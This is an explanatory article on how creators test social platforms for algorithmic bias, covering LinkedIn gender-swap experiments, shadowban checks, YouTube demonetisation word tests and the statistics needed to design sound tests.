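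The change Cornish made matters more than the exact figure. Briefly's *How Changing 1 Detail Led This Founder to a 400 Percent Boost* prints the opening of Cornish's About section before and after the change. The old version began with school-based therapy and told how Cornish came to worry about ethics in mental health technology. The new one introduced a "strategist who builds and scales ethical mental health brands". This changed Cornish's apparent occupation as well as the tone, and LinkedIn says it uses a member's position and industry to decide what appears in the feed. LinkedIn could therefore have shown the posts to different people without taking Cornish's gender into account.

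The result could therefore have come from direct use of gender, a proxy for it in the language or the job description, or readers' taste for confident writing, and the test could not separate them. Cornish could have learned more by changing only the setting for one period and only the writing for another. She gave more weight to the writing as an explanation after a post about the experiment got fewer impressions than she had become used to that week. "I used my own voice, not a fake male voice," she wrote.

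Descriptions of the test soon left out the rewriting. The Job Insiders' *What happens when women pretend to be men on LinkedIn?* (2026) describes the test as "same content, same network, same posting behavior", but a few lines later lists more masculine language among the changes. Someone who read only the first description would think the test isolated the algorithm's direct use of gender.

The trend was a confounder too. Rachel Fairley, a branding specialist whose posts had been getting between 30 and 300 views, switched her profile to male on International Men's Day and had 55 reposts within two hours. Her posts that day were about the switch, at a time when many people on LinkedIn were arguing about the topic. Fairley replied to critics that people have to see a post before they can share it, and that her older posts were doing better as well. LinkedIn must have shown the post to someone,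 as she says, but a few early readers who care about the topic can set off much wider distribution, and some of the people who arrive that way will look at older posts.

### When the switch lowered reach

Cass Cooper, a Black writer and inclusion strategist, suspected that white women who repeated Cornish's test were overlooking race. Telford reports that Cooper's reach fell drastically in as little as a day after she made her profile look like a white man's, and that posting as a Black man produced even worse results. Rosseinsky and Hinchliffe mention only the switch to a Black man. Cooper concluded that "Black + male is not treated the same as white + male".

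Cooper's result counts against the theory that a male profile raises everyone's reach. It is weaker evidence about race. If Telford has the sequence right, Cooper lost reach even while she appeared to be a white man, when a system that favoured white men should have increased it. Her followers may have scrolled past a person they did not recognise, or those may have been poor days. Yvonne Jackson, a founder and AI product manager, removed her ethnicity from LinkedIn without changing her gender, which she says brought "an immediate lift". She changed less than Cooper did, but hers is also a single before-and-after comparison.

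Russo describes a man who changed his name from Daniel to Daniela and identified as a woman on the site. His numbers fell by 26% on the first day and 48% on the second, rose by 38% on the third and fell by 37% on the fourth. Russo adds these up to a net decrease of 73%, but percentages do not add that way. If each figure compares a day with the day before, his numbers fell by about 67% overall (0.74 × 0.52 × 1.38 × 0.63 ≈ 0.33). If each compares a day with his old average, he was only about 18% below it over the four days. His numbers rose on the third day while the profile was still female, so they could move by that much without any new change to it.

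### LinkedIn's reply

In November 2025 Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI and AI governance, answered the women on the company's engineering blog. She wrote that age, race, gender and other demographic details play no part in how visible LinkedIn's software makes a post. The software uses hundreds of other signals, including a member's position, industry, network and activity. According to Jain, LinkedIn's staff had tested some of the posts and comparisons that members had published, and found that the posts received different levels of engagement but their distribution was "not influenced by gender, pronouns, or any other demographic information". She added that unequal reach in a side-by-side comparison of two posts does not automatically imply bias, and that the amount of content competing for attention had grown rapidly.

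LinkedIn's staff can inspect the system, and the mixed results of the swaps give little reason to doubt their denial that it uses gender directly. How much LinkedIn's own tests support that denial depends on how many posts the staff examined and how small an effect they could have detected. A company spokesperson told Rosseinsky that LinkedIn also evaluates its systems "across millions of posts", including for gender-related disparities. These evaluations are not evidence that gender affects the ranking, because LinkedIn cannot look for a gap between men and women without knowing which members are which. Social Media Today nevertheless thought it odd that a company that ignores gender would measure its effects.

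The reply does less to rule out bias through proxies. Suppose LinkedIn gave more reach to posts by senior executives, and 70% of senior executives were men. Changing the gender on any one profile would not change its reach, yet men would get more reach on average. Hinchliffe makes a similar argument about position and network, which already reflect men's advantages in business.

LinkedIn's researchers have long known about this problem. One of them, Saint-Jacques, told Fortune (2020) that treating people the same way may not produce equal outcomes, and that companies should examine outcomes as closely as process. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which Jain co-wrote, notes that several definitions of fairness are mutually incompatible. LinkedIn can therefore be right that gender does not influence distribution, in the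 sense that changing it on a profile has no effect, while women can also be right that they reach fewer people than men who write equally useful posts.

The reply also doesn't rule out the audience as a source of bias. Rosseinsky gives LinkedIn's membership as 57% men and 43% women. If members of either sex are more likely to react to a man's post, a model that predicts reactions can pass that preference on. Jain says that LinkedIn tests whether its feed ranks any group "systematically" lower than another. If the test compares only posts with equal predicted reactions, it will miss any prejudice already in the predictions.

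Outsiders could check some of this with the company's help. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes an audit in which researchers ran queries on 70 million LinkedIn feed ranking events across 18 industry categories without seeing any individual's records. The queries covered industries and job advertisements, but a similar audit could show whether men and women in the same industry, with similar posts, get the same reach.

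Language models make it more plausible that a ranking system could use a post's text as a proxy for its author's gender or other traits. According to Social Media Today, LinkedIn has described its newer ranking system as "powered by LLMs" and better at understanding what a post is about. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose language models on 10,000 posts from X, whose 1,000 authors had stated their gender, age and other traits in a survey. Each model repeatedly chose 10 posts to recommend out of 100. In some trials it saw only the text, and in others it also saw likes, follower counts or the authors' traits.

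Given only the text of posts, Claude and Gemini favoured those by men, while GPT-4o Mini mildly favoured those by women. When Pagan and colleagues asked for controversial posts, men's share of the recommended posts was 11.5 percentage points higher than their share of the posts not recommended, but the gap was close to zero when they asked for popular or engaging posts. Differences in topic, length and tone explained part, but not all, of the preference for one gender's posts.

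The models were ready-made and chose among posts from X, so the results do not show whether LinkedIn's system is biased or in which direction. They do show a gap that even the cleanest profile swap would miss, because adding the authors' traits to the text and platform data changed the models' choices very little. On a system like that, a woman who changed only her gender setting would see almost no difference in reach and might wrongly conclude that her posts had the same chance as a man's.

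## Yes-or-no checks of visibility and eligibility

The posting experiments on LinkedIn compared view counts, which can double or halve for no visible reason. Testing is simpler when a creator suspects that a platform will hide a post altogether, refuse a phrase or withhold advertising, because the creator only has to check whether that happens.

A creator can often repeat such a check within minutes. Suppose someone enters two phrases into a form five times each, in mixed order, and the form always refuses one and always accepts the other. If the five refusals had fallen at random, the chance of all five landing on the suspected phrase would be 1 in 252. The cooking-video test, by comparison, needed 20 videos and several weeks, and could still have missed a modest penalty.

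The audience also has less influence on the result. YouTube can decide whether a video may carry ads before anyone has liked or even seen it. But these checks are narrow, since a post can turn up in every search and still appear in hardly anyone's feed.

These checks can produce false positives, which suggest a restriction that does not exist, and false negatives, which miss a real one.

### Looking for a post from another account

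The best-known check for a shadowban is to use a second account to search for one of the creator's posts. The creator picks a public post that is at least a day old, copies an unusual phrase from it, and searches for the phrase from an account that has never followed or visited the main one. A logged-out browser also works if the platform allows searches without an account. Sorting the results by date helps, because sorting by relevance may put the post too far down to notice. The creator also opens the post's direct link. If the link works but the search finds nothing, the post is still up but missing from search, at least for that viewer.

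A post can be missing from search results for reasons other than bias. Search uses an index, a stored list of posts that the platform updates with a delay, so a new post may not be in it yet. During an outage, a search may return only some of the matching posts. Results can also depend on the searcher's country, language, age and settings, including filters for sensitive material.

To guard against these false positives, the creator can search for a similar post that someone else published at about the same time. If both posts are missing, the problem is probably the search or the second account. If only the creator's post is missing, and searches from two or three unrelated accounts still don't find it the next day, the platform is probably leaving it out, though the check doesn't show why.

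False negatives are harder to avoid. A second account that follows the main one may find posts that strangers cannot. More importantly, many demotions do not affect search. X lists removal from search and removal from the For You timeline as separate measures, so a creator whose posts are missing only from the timeline will pass every search test. In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) observes that platforms mostly treat moderation and recommendation as different functions and assign them to different product teams, but argues that reducing a post's circulation should count as moderation too.

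Checking for a post under a hashtag works much like searching for it. A post may be missing without having been restricted, because new posts push older ones down the page of a busy hashtag within minutes, and some hashtag pages show only a selection. The check is more reliable with a rarely used hashtag sorted by date. The platform may also have restricted the hashtag itself, in which case other people's posts will be missing too. Such a restriction would apply to a topic, but it could still affect some groups of creators more than others. A post that appears under the hashtag may still be demoted elsewhere.

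### Public testers and what they found on Twitter

A public shadowban tester is a website that runs such searches for anyone who enters a username. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, name shadowban.eu as the first such site for Twitter. Its makers published their code and explained their techniques, so others could see exactly what a positive result meant. The site's methods covered three kinds of restriction:

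- **Suggestion ban:** Twitter never suggests the account to people who are searching for users or mentioning them in a post.
- **Search ban:** The account never appears in search results, even for its exact username.
- **Ghost ban:** Other users see the notice "This tweet is unavailable" in place of the account's posts.

*Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* reports that in 2018 Twitter's search bar briefly stopped completing the usernames of several prominent Republicans, including Representatives Jim Jordan, Mark Meadows and Matt Gaetz. The first check would have caught this. Twitter acknowledged some problems that July but presented them as bugs it had fixed.

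To test whether bugs were a plausible explanation, Le Merrer and colleagues ran the three checks on more than 2.5 million profiles in April 2020. They started from four groups of accounts and worked outwards to the people those accounts had replied to or retweeted. At least one restriction applied to 2.34% of the profiles around randomly chosen accounts, 1.97% around suspected bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of the French parliament. The random accounts all dated from before late 2015, so the 2.34% figure may not hold for newer users.

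A single check can miss a restriction because the restrictions only partly overlap. The crawl found 41,071 suggestion bans, 23,219 search bans and 3,681 ghost bans. Of the users with a suggestion ban, 53% also had a search ban and 9% had a ghost ban. The 47% without a search ban would have wrongly concluded that nothing was wrong if they had searched only for their own exact username.

Le Merrer and colleagues say their method produces no false positives, because every user it flags was less visible at the time of the crawl, though it can miss restrictions that nobody has a test for. This is reasonable as a claim about visibility, but it doesn't establish that Twitter decided to restrict the user, since a temporary fault in search could have had the same effect.

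To test the bug explanation, the researchers assumed that a bug would affect every account with the same probability. Restricted users' contacts should then have been restricted at the ordinary rate of 2.34%, but the actual rate was 9.3%. In one network of 703 profiles, 45.4% had a restriction, which would be practically impossible if restrictions were random. The data therefore rule out a bug that affects users at random, but many bugs affect some groups more than others. A spam filter that misclassifies one community's slang would produce clusters of restricted accounts, and so would a deliberate policy against that community.

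Le Merrer and colleagues also trained a model to use 18 public features of a profile to predict whether Twitter had restricted it. The model was right 80.6% of the time on a set of profiles, half of them restricted. The most useful features were how much media the user had posted, how many accounts they followed, and how many posts and likes they had made. These mostly measure activity, so a filter aimed at automated accounts could explain the result, but so could other things.

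In *Silenced on social media*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) repeatedly tested a stratified random sample of about 25,000 US accounts for shadowbans in 2020 and 2021. Shadowbans were relatively rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to have one, and verified accounts were less likely.

Their earlier paper, *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021), found little evidence that Twitter was more likely to shadowban right-wing accounts, after controlling for incivility, bot-like behaviour and the size of each account's network. These controls are appropriate for testing whether Twitter treated similar accounts differently because of their politics. The result does not show that left-wing and right-wing users were shadowbanned at the same overall rate, because one group may have behaved more often in ways that led to shadowbans.

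None of these rates can be applied to X today. Anyone can now buy the verification that was associated with fewer shadowbans in 2020 and 2021. In 2023, X also stopped letting logged-out visitors search, which ended the simplest version of the second-account check. But X's label report can now reveal restrictions that no search would detect.

### Phrases that a form refuses

Creators can also submit nearly identical items and see which ones the platform refuses. In July 2021, the comedian Ziggi Tyler tried to update his profile in TikTok's Creator Marketplace, which Gizmodo describes as a trial feature that connected popular creators with sponsors. *TikTok's algorithm misreads creator's pro-Black profile as a threat* (Smith, 2021) reports that the form rejected "Black", "Black Lives Matter", "Black success", "Pro-Black" and "I am a Black man". It accepted "Pro-white" and "supporting white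 supremacy".

Tyler recorded his screen as he typed. TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* (2021) describes the notice he received to remove "any inappropriate content" before continuing. This was a much stronger test than most profile swaps because only the phrase changed, while the person, form and time stayed the same, and no audience was involved. Other creators with access to the Marketplace could try the same phrases.

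TikTok confirmed the fault in a statement carried by Daily Dot, saying that its protections against hate speech were "erroneously set to flag phrases without respect to word order". Such a filter could flag a harmless sentence because it uses the same words as a hateful one. The company apologised, said it had fixed the error, and added that Black Lives Matter did not violate its policies.

TikTok's explanation may not cover everything Tyler found. Word order can't matter when there is only one word, so the explanation fits the refusal of "Black" only if the filter read that word together with the rest of his profile. Typing each phrase into an otherwise empty profile would have tested this. Ignoring word order also doesn't explain why the filter accepted "supporting white supremacy", which points to a second gap in the filter.

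Tyler's test showed that the form treated the phrases differently, and TikTok's response established that this was an error. Neither shows how TikTok's recommender treated his videos, because the Marketplace was a separate system for arranging sponsorships.

### The YouTube title test

The most ambitious test of this kind examined demonetisation, in which YouTube removes or limits the ads on a video, reducing its creator's income. LGBTQ creators had long suspected that words such as "gay" in a title could trigger it. In 2019 three people set out to check: Andrew, who ran the channel YouTube Analyzed; Sealow, the head of the research firm Ocelot AI; and Een, of the commentary channel Nerd City.

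The testers uploaded videos of one or two seconds, with nothing in the picture or sound that could affect the demonetisation decision, and changed the title. Tubefilter's *Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency Amid New Study* (2019) reports that the videos were unlisted, so only people with the link could watch them, and that the channel had no earlier trouble with demonetisation. The published spreadsheet covered 15,296 terms.

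The Verge's *YouTube moderation bots punish videos tagged as ‘gay’ or ‘lesbian,’ study finds* describes two rounds of word tests. Andrew tested about 15,300 words by hand between 2 June and 5 July, using common terms from Webster's Dictionary, Urban Dictionary and Google searches. Sealow then automated a second round of 14,000 words, which ran until 21 July. Each result took about two hours.

About 900 words made a video lose its ads, according to Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*, who studied the creators' materials but did not repeat the test. The results were inconsistent. Tubefilter notes that videos always lost ads for "abortion" but never for "abortions", and that they lost ads for "bold" and "Colorado" but not for some slurs. Videos consistently lost ads for "gay", but not for "straight" or "heterosexual". They usually kept ads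 for "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" and "queer", although the creators recorded mixed results for three of those four words.

The single-word results therefore only partly support the claim that YouTube's software penalised LGBTQ vocabulary. A second experiment provides better evidence. The creators took 100 titles from the top search results for "gay", "lesbian" and "LGBTQ", and checked that the original videos complied with YouTube's rules. They then put the titles on their own test videos, and 33 lost ads, including "Top 10 Lesbian Couples in Hollywood Who Got Married", according to The Independent. When the creators replaced the LGBTQ words with words such as "happy" and "friend", all 33 kept their ads.

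Chance is a poor explanation for that result. If every upload had a 33% risk of losing ads whatever its title, the probability that all 33 would pass the second time would be about two in a million. YouTube could have changed its software between the two rounds, but uploading the original titles again alongside the altered ones would rule that out. "Straight" would also have been a better substitute for "gay" than "happy", because it would have changed only which sexual orientation the title mentioned.

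A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the company had no list of LGBTQ-related words that trigger demonetisation. The spokesperson said YouTube used machine learning to judge videos against its advertising rules, and encouraged creators to appeal because the system sometimes made mistakes. The company also said it checked each new classifier it launched, the software that makes these judgements, for bias by comparing videos from LGBTQ creators with videos from the whole site.

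The denial and the test results are compatible, because a classifier can learn to penalise a word that no employee has put on a list. Sealow thought this had happened. He told Tubefilter that human reviewers had confirmed the loss of ads both for LGBTQ creators who talked about sex and for hateful videos about LGBTQ people. A classifier trained on those decisions could learn to penalise the words that both groups of videos used. Sealow and Een said they did not believe YouTube was deliberately homophobic.

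Sealow's account also helps explain the odd pairs. He believed that the classifier gave each video a score from 0 to 1 and that YouTube withheld ads above some threshold, with 0.35 as his made-up example. If "abortion" scored 0.36 and "abortions" 0.34, the two would get opposite results, and a creator who saw only those yes-or-no results couldn't tell how close either score was to the threshold.

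The empty videos isolated the effect of the title, since they had no speech, images or audience and gave the software little else to go on. A real 20-minute video gives it much more evidence, so the 33% figure is a poor guide to how often real videos by LGBTQ creators lost their ads. The creators themselves warned against reading too much into individual words, writing that their list "should not be viewed as 'banned words on youtube'" (text reproduced in Boing Boing's *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said*, 2019). Even so, Kingsley and colleagues found a creator who intended to consult the list for every video.

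Kingsley and colleagues also counted the words on the list that related to particular groups, including 51 about gender, 33 about disability and 16 about race. These counts cannot show which group fared worst without the number of words tested in each category. The list also included "audit", "bias" and "evidence", but a long enough list will contain words that seem to confirm almost any suspicion.

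### An academic audit of the same system

A year later, Dunna, Keith and colleagues (2022), in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*, studied demonetisation in real videos. Between 22 July and 9 September 2020 they followed 354,884 videos from 9,695 channels, which they found through YouTube's Trending page and links on Reddit, including some from political forums and forums that Reddit had banned or restricted. At the time, YouTube showed ads only on videos that were earning money for their creators, so the researchers inferred whether a video was monetised by checking its page's code for instructions to play ads. They loaded each page five times per check and checked every video at least once every two hours.

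About 0.5% of the videos lost their ads after publication, and YouTube later restored ads to more than a quarter of these videos. Among 740 videos whose captions contained LGBTQ terms, the rate was 0.512%, almost the same as for the whole collection. No title word led to a loss of ads every time. Videos with "spiderman" in the title had the highest rate, 30.3%, possibly because the character often appears in unsuitable videos aimed at children.

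The two studies looked at different stages, so these results don't necessarily contradict the creators' test. The creators recorded YouTube's decision on ads soon after upload, before any audience had seen the video. Dunna and colleagues counted public videos that had ads and then lost them. They set aside 40,851 videos that never showed ads, because they could not tell whether YouTube had refused ads or the creator had chosen not to run them. That group included any video that was refused ads at upload and published anyway, so they could not have detected a bias at upload.

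There are other reasons for caution. A rate of 0.512% among 740 videos is about four videos, enough to reveal only a very large difference. YouTube may also have improved its classifier since 2019, and it was relying more heavily on automation during the pandemic. Some creators had already changed their behaviour. One film reviewer told Kingsley and colleagues that he had left "lesbian" and "LGBT" out of the tags on a review because he worried about triggering something.

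The audit did raise a concern that the creators' test had not focused on. Videos about Islam lost ads at a rate of 4.23%, more than eight times the average, and YouTube restored ads to only 1.9% of those. High rates for basketball videos were easy to explain because many contained copyrighted footage of games, but the researchers found no such reason when they watched the videos about Islam, and they call this potentially problematic bias.

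They also checked whether channels lost viewers when their videos lost ads. Growth in a channel's views slowed by 9.9% on average in the week after a video lost its ads, compared with a 1.9% increase in a comparison group. The difference of 11.8 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 21.5. It came mainly from channels with between 100,000 and a million subscribers, while smaller and larger channels showed no clear loss. A controversial video might put off both advertisers and viewers, so the slowdown doesn't establish that YouTube recommends demonetised videos less.

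Outsiders can no longer use the researchers' method in the same way. In November 2020, YouTube began to allow ads on videos that earn their creators nothing, so an ad is no longer a reliable sign that a video earns its creator money. Creators can still see the status of their own videos. Titles still matter because YouTube withholds all ad earnings from videos with the strongest profanity in the title or thumbnail.

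Repeating the creators' test would now be difficult too. YouTube doesn't let channels earn from videos that feel interchangeable, and it applies that rule to the whole channel. A channel that uploaded thousands of two-second videos could lose its ads for being repetitive, and every word tested after that would look like a trigger. Anyone repeating the test would need to upload a video with a harmless title at regular intervals and stop as soon as one of those lost its ads. It is safer to use a real video that the creator already plans to publish. The creator uploads it as unlisted, notes the automatic decision, changes one word in the title and waits for a new decision, then restores the original word to see whether the first result returns.

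## How much of a change in views is chance, and how to design around it

View counts are much less repeatable than the result of typing a phrase into a form, which will usually reject the same phrase again a minute later. A creator who suspects a loss of reach therefore has to know how much views vary when nothing has changed.

View counts vary a great deal because a small number of posts collect most of the views. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly every post still available from one hour in April 2024, about 5.2 million. The mean was 2,533 views, but the most common count was only about 100. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counted the first-week views of 248 million videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The top 0.1% of videos got 58.8% of those views, and the bottom 80% got 1.6%.

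A creator's follower count only partly predicts how many plays a video gets. *#TulsaFlop* (2020), a study of 80,682 TikTok videos, reports a correlation of 0.48 between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Those figures mix posts by different people, but a creator testing an algorithm needs to know how much posts from one account vary. Chen and colleagues measured this by ranking all videos by views and checking how widely each creator's videos were spread through the ranking. The spread was wider on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, a Chinese platform for longer videos, for popular and unpopular creators alike. Short-video creators can therefore expect especially uneven results from post to post, though the spread of ranks doesn't show how many times more views one post will get than another.

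Identical posts can get different numbers of retweets. In *The effect of wording on message propagation*, Tan, Lee and Pang (2014) found 632,000 pairs of tweets in which the same author had posted the same text twice. The correlation between the two retweet counts was 0.85 when the author had more than 5,000 followers and repeated the tweet within 12 hours, and 0.31 for all the other pairs. Part of the correlation arises because some authors always get more retweets than others. Twitter showed tweets in strict chronological order at the time, so a ranking algorithm can't explain the differences within pairs.

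In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million tweets to try to predict retweets before they happened. Their best model used the user's past success, follower count and the tweet's topic, among other things, and explained 48% of the variance in retweets. Past success accounted for most of that. The content a tweet linked to explained less than 5% alone. A model with more information might explain some of the remaining variance, but Martin and colleagues suspect that much of it is randomness in how posts spread.

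### The same songs in eight markets

A creator can't find out how a post would have done on a second run. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) got around this by running the same market several times. On its website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

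The site assigned visitors to groups at random. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Visitors in the other groups, called "worlds", also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The two experiments had eight worlds each, and every song started with zero downloads in each world.

The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Salganik and colleagues judged a song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who could not see the download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The site listed songs in random order in the first experiment and by current popularity in the second, where success was more unequal and harder to predict. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, a 2009 reanalysis, describes one run in which, after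 834 downloads, the leading song had 81 and another had none.

A recommender that promotes whatever early viewers liked can make early luck grow, just as that popularity list can. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants in which the experimenters reversed the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Later experiments disagree about why this happens. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites one in which a song or story's position in the list mattered twice as much as seeing other people's choices, and another in which those choices had no effect. A recommender controls position, and *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) adds that a market becomes predictable if the site ranks songs by quality instead of popularity. So how much of a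 post's reach is luck probably depends on how the platform ranks posts, and creators have to estimate it from their own numbers.

### How often views quadruple by chance

Views tend to multiply, so ratios describe changes in them better than differences do. The natural logarithm turns ratios into differences, so a doubling adds 0.69 to the logarithm whether views go from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

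If the natural logarithm of a post's views followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, an account whose median post gets 1,000 views would get between 370 and 2,700 views on about two-thirds of its posts, and more than 7,100 on one in 40.

Suppose the creator changes something that makes no difference, and compares one post from before the change with one from after it. The gap between the logarithms of their view counts has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A quadrupling is a gap of 1.39, just under one standard deviation, so the later post will get at least four times the views of the earlier one about 16% of the time, and at least twice the views about 31% of the time. If 100 people each compare two posts like this, with no bias at all, about 16 will see their views at least quadruple and about 16 others will see them fall to a quarter or less.

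A standard deviation of 1 is an assumption, but not an unreasonably large one. Among the similar LinkedIn posts that Herrington compared, the most successful got 186 times as many impressions as the least successful. With a standard deviation of 1, the best of 74 posts would typically get about 120 times as many as the worst.

Creators can replace the assumption with a figure calculated from their own posts. In a spreadsheet, they can list the views that about 30 ordinary posts each had at the same age, take the natural logarithm of each number and calculate the standard deviation of the logarithms. For example, views of 400, 700, 1,000, 1,500, 2,500 and 9,000 give a standard deviation of about 1.1.

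### How many posts a test needs

Averaging over several posts reduces the effect of luck. If a creator publishes n posts with a change and n without it, the difference between the two groups' average log views has a standard error of √(2σ²/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of views. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce.

By convention, researchers call a result significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. That requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. But if the true effect were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives the number of posts in each condition:

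n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio the creator wants to detect, so it is 1.39 for a quadrupling and 0.69 for a doubling.

| True effect of the change | Posts per condition if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the views | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Twice the views | 9 | 33 | 74 |
| 25% more views | 79 | 315 | 709 |

The formula is only approximate when n is very small. By this formula, a creator with a standard deviation of 1 needs 18 posts to test for a fourfold effect and 630 to test for a 25% rise. Someone who posts three times a week would need four years to publish 630 posts, and the platform would have changed its algorithm repeatedly by then. A test on a single account is unlikely to detect a steady 25% penalty, even though it could cost the creator a quarter of their income.

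The earlier cooking-video test had ten videos in each group, too few to test for a 30% drop in views. With a standard deviation of 1, a gap that large would appear about one time in four even if there were no penalty. Reliably detecting a true 30% drop would take 124 videos per group.

Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. With ten posts per condition, a difference is significant only if one condition gets at least 2.4 times the views of the other. If the true effect is a 25% rise, the test will usually miss it, and in the rare cases when the increase is significant, it will appear to be 140% or more.

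The requirement may be even higher, because the formula treats each post as independent. Garimella and West (2019), in *Hot Streaks on Social Media*, studied Twitter users who had at least one tweet with 50 retweets. Depending on the sample, between 59% and 86% had a "hot streak", a run of more than ten tweets with unusually many retweets. When the researchers shuffled the order of each user's tweets, fewer than 30% had one. A creator therefore learns less from ten posts in one good month than from ten posts spread over a year. Rechecking the same ten posts' views every hour adds even less, and counting each reading as a new result is pseudoreplication.

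### How ordinary variation comes to look like proof

Creators usually test an algorithm after a slump in views, as Megan Cornish did on LinkedIn. A slump usually includes some bad luck that will not repeat, so views tend to recover whatever the creator does, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

The effect can be large. Suppose a creator decides to change something after a post that did worse than 95% of the others. With a standard deviation of 1, that post got about a fifth of the usual views. Even if the change does nothing, the chance that the next post gets at least four times as many views is about 60%, not 16%. A creator can avoid this problem by leaving that post out of the comparison and collecting new posts for both conditions.

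Slumps can also last a while and then end. Garimella and West found that retweets tended to build up before a user's most successful tweet and fall off after it. They traced hot streaks to new retweeters who arrived suddenly and soon lost interest. A creator who changes a profile while an audience is building will credit the change with growth that had already begun, and one who changes it just after a hit may blame the change for the decline. Comparing whole weeks instead of single posts doesn't solve this.

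Other people's results are misleading in a different way, because nobody sees all of them. Suppose that, of the 100 people who each compared two posts, everyone whose views quadrupled announces it and one in 20 of the rest mentions their result. The public will see 16 quadruplings and about four other outcomes, so some 80% of the published results will show a huge effect that does not exist. This can happen without anyone lying, because few people would think to post "I changed my settings and nothing much happened".

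Stopping a test when the numbers look good similarly raises the risk of a false alarm, even within a single account. A creator who plans ten posts per condition but stops after four because the gap is big may have checked the results several times, and each check was another opportunity to mistake chance for a real difference. If someone applies the 5% standard after each of five equal batches of posts and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With ten batches, it is 19%. Extending a test for another week or two because the results are disappointing also raises the risk, since it adds another check.

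The more changes a creator tests, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to have an effect by chance. Suppose a creator tries a new photo, shorter posts, fewer hashtags, a different posting time and a male name, and tests each separately. Even if none has any effect, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. Tan and colleagues tested 39 features of a tweet's wording and used the Bonferroni correction to guard against such false positives. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a feature had to reach about 0.13% to pass. Few creators have enough posts to meet such a strict threshold.

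Even when a creator tests only one change, the result can depend on the choice of analysis. Ibrahim and Girmay analysed the same TikTok data in 24 defensible ways, varying the outcome, the languages included and what counted as one observation. Nineteen of the analyses showed a significant difference between political sides, but not all in favour of the same side. A creator who can choose between views, likes, shares and new followers, over one day or one week, with or without the viral post, has at least as much freedom. Most people who use that freedom do so honestly, choosing whichever number seems to reflect what happened.

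### A test built on coin flips

A better test fixes most of these choices before the first post goes up. Suppose a creator on LinkedIn wants to know whether the gender setting affects reach. They could post every Monday and Thursday at 9 a.m. for 12 weeks and treat each week's two posts as a pair.

The creator first writes both posts for the week, which should be on similar topics, in the same format and about the same length. A coin flip then decides whether the profile will say "male" on Monday and "female" on Thursday, or the other way round. The creator writes the posts before flipping the coin because someone who already knows which post will go out under the male setting may unintentionally save the better idea for it.

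Flipping a coin also guards against factors the creator has not thought of. Thursdays may be better than Mondays, a platform may update its algorithm in week five, and a post may benefit from a hot streak, but none of these depends on how the coin lands, so over many pairs they help both settings about equally. A single switch from female to male offers no such protection. With coin flips, the setting goes back and forth throughout the test, and an outside event would have to follow the same random pattern to imitate the setting's effect.

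Publishing the identical post twice makes for a poor comparison because the copies would interfere with each other. In Tan and colleagues' data, when the second copy came much later or the author had fewer followers, the first tended to get more retweets. *The Untold Story of the Clones* (2013), a study of near-identical videos on YouTube, also found that people who uploaded the same content early had an advantage.

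The creator needs one outcome, measured when each post reaches the same age. This example uses impressions after exactly 72 hours, because the setting may change on Thursday morning, and any impressions Monday's post gets after that would come under the wrong setting. On Twitter, 72 hours was more than enough. According to *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), nearly a third of the tweets that got views on their first day got none in the next two, and only about one in 20 had their views grow by more than half. Videos may need longer. Steel and colleagues found that the most common delay between a TikTok post and a comment on it was just under a day, so plenty of viewers arrive after that. If the creator is changing the post itself, such as by adding a suspect word, they can wait a week or two before reading the numbers.

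A placebo is a change that should make no difference. Whenever the coin calls for "female", the creator could edit some trivial detail elsewhere on the profile, so that both posts follow a profile edit. Otherwise, if LinkedIn gave a small boost to any recently updated profile, it might look like an advantage for men. Ideally, a colleague who helps run the account would make all the edits without telling the creator which setting was active, so that the creator could not answer comments more eagerly under one setting.

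Creators can run another kind of placebo test on old posts. They pair up the posts, flip a coin to label one of each pair "changed", and run the planned analysis. Since nothing really changed, a method that keeps finding effects is faulty. Ibrahim and Girmay did this on a larger scale by randomly reassigning the political sides of their TikTok accounts 3,000 times. The test they relied on, which used one value per account, found a significant difference in about 4% of the reassignments, compared with the 5% they had designed it for.

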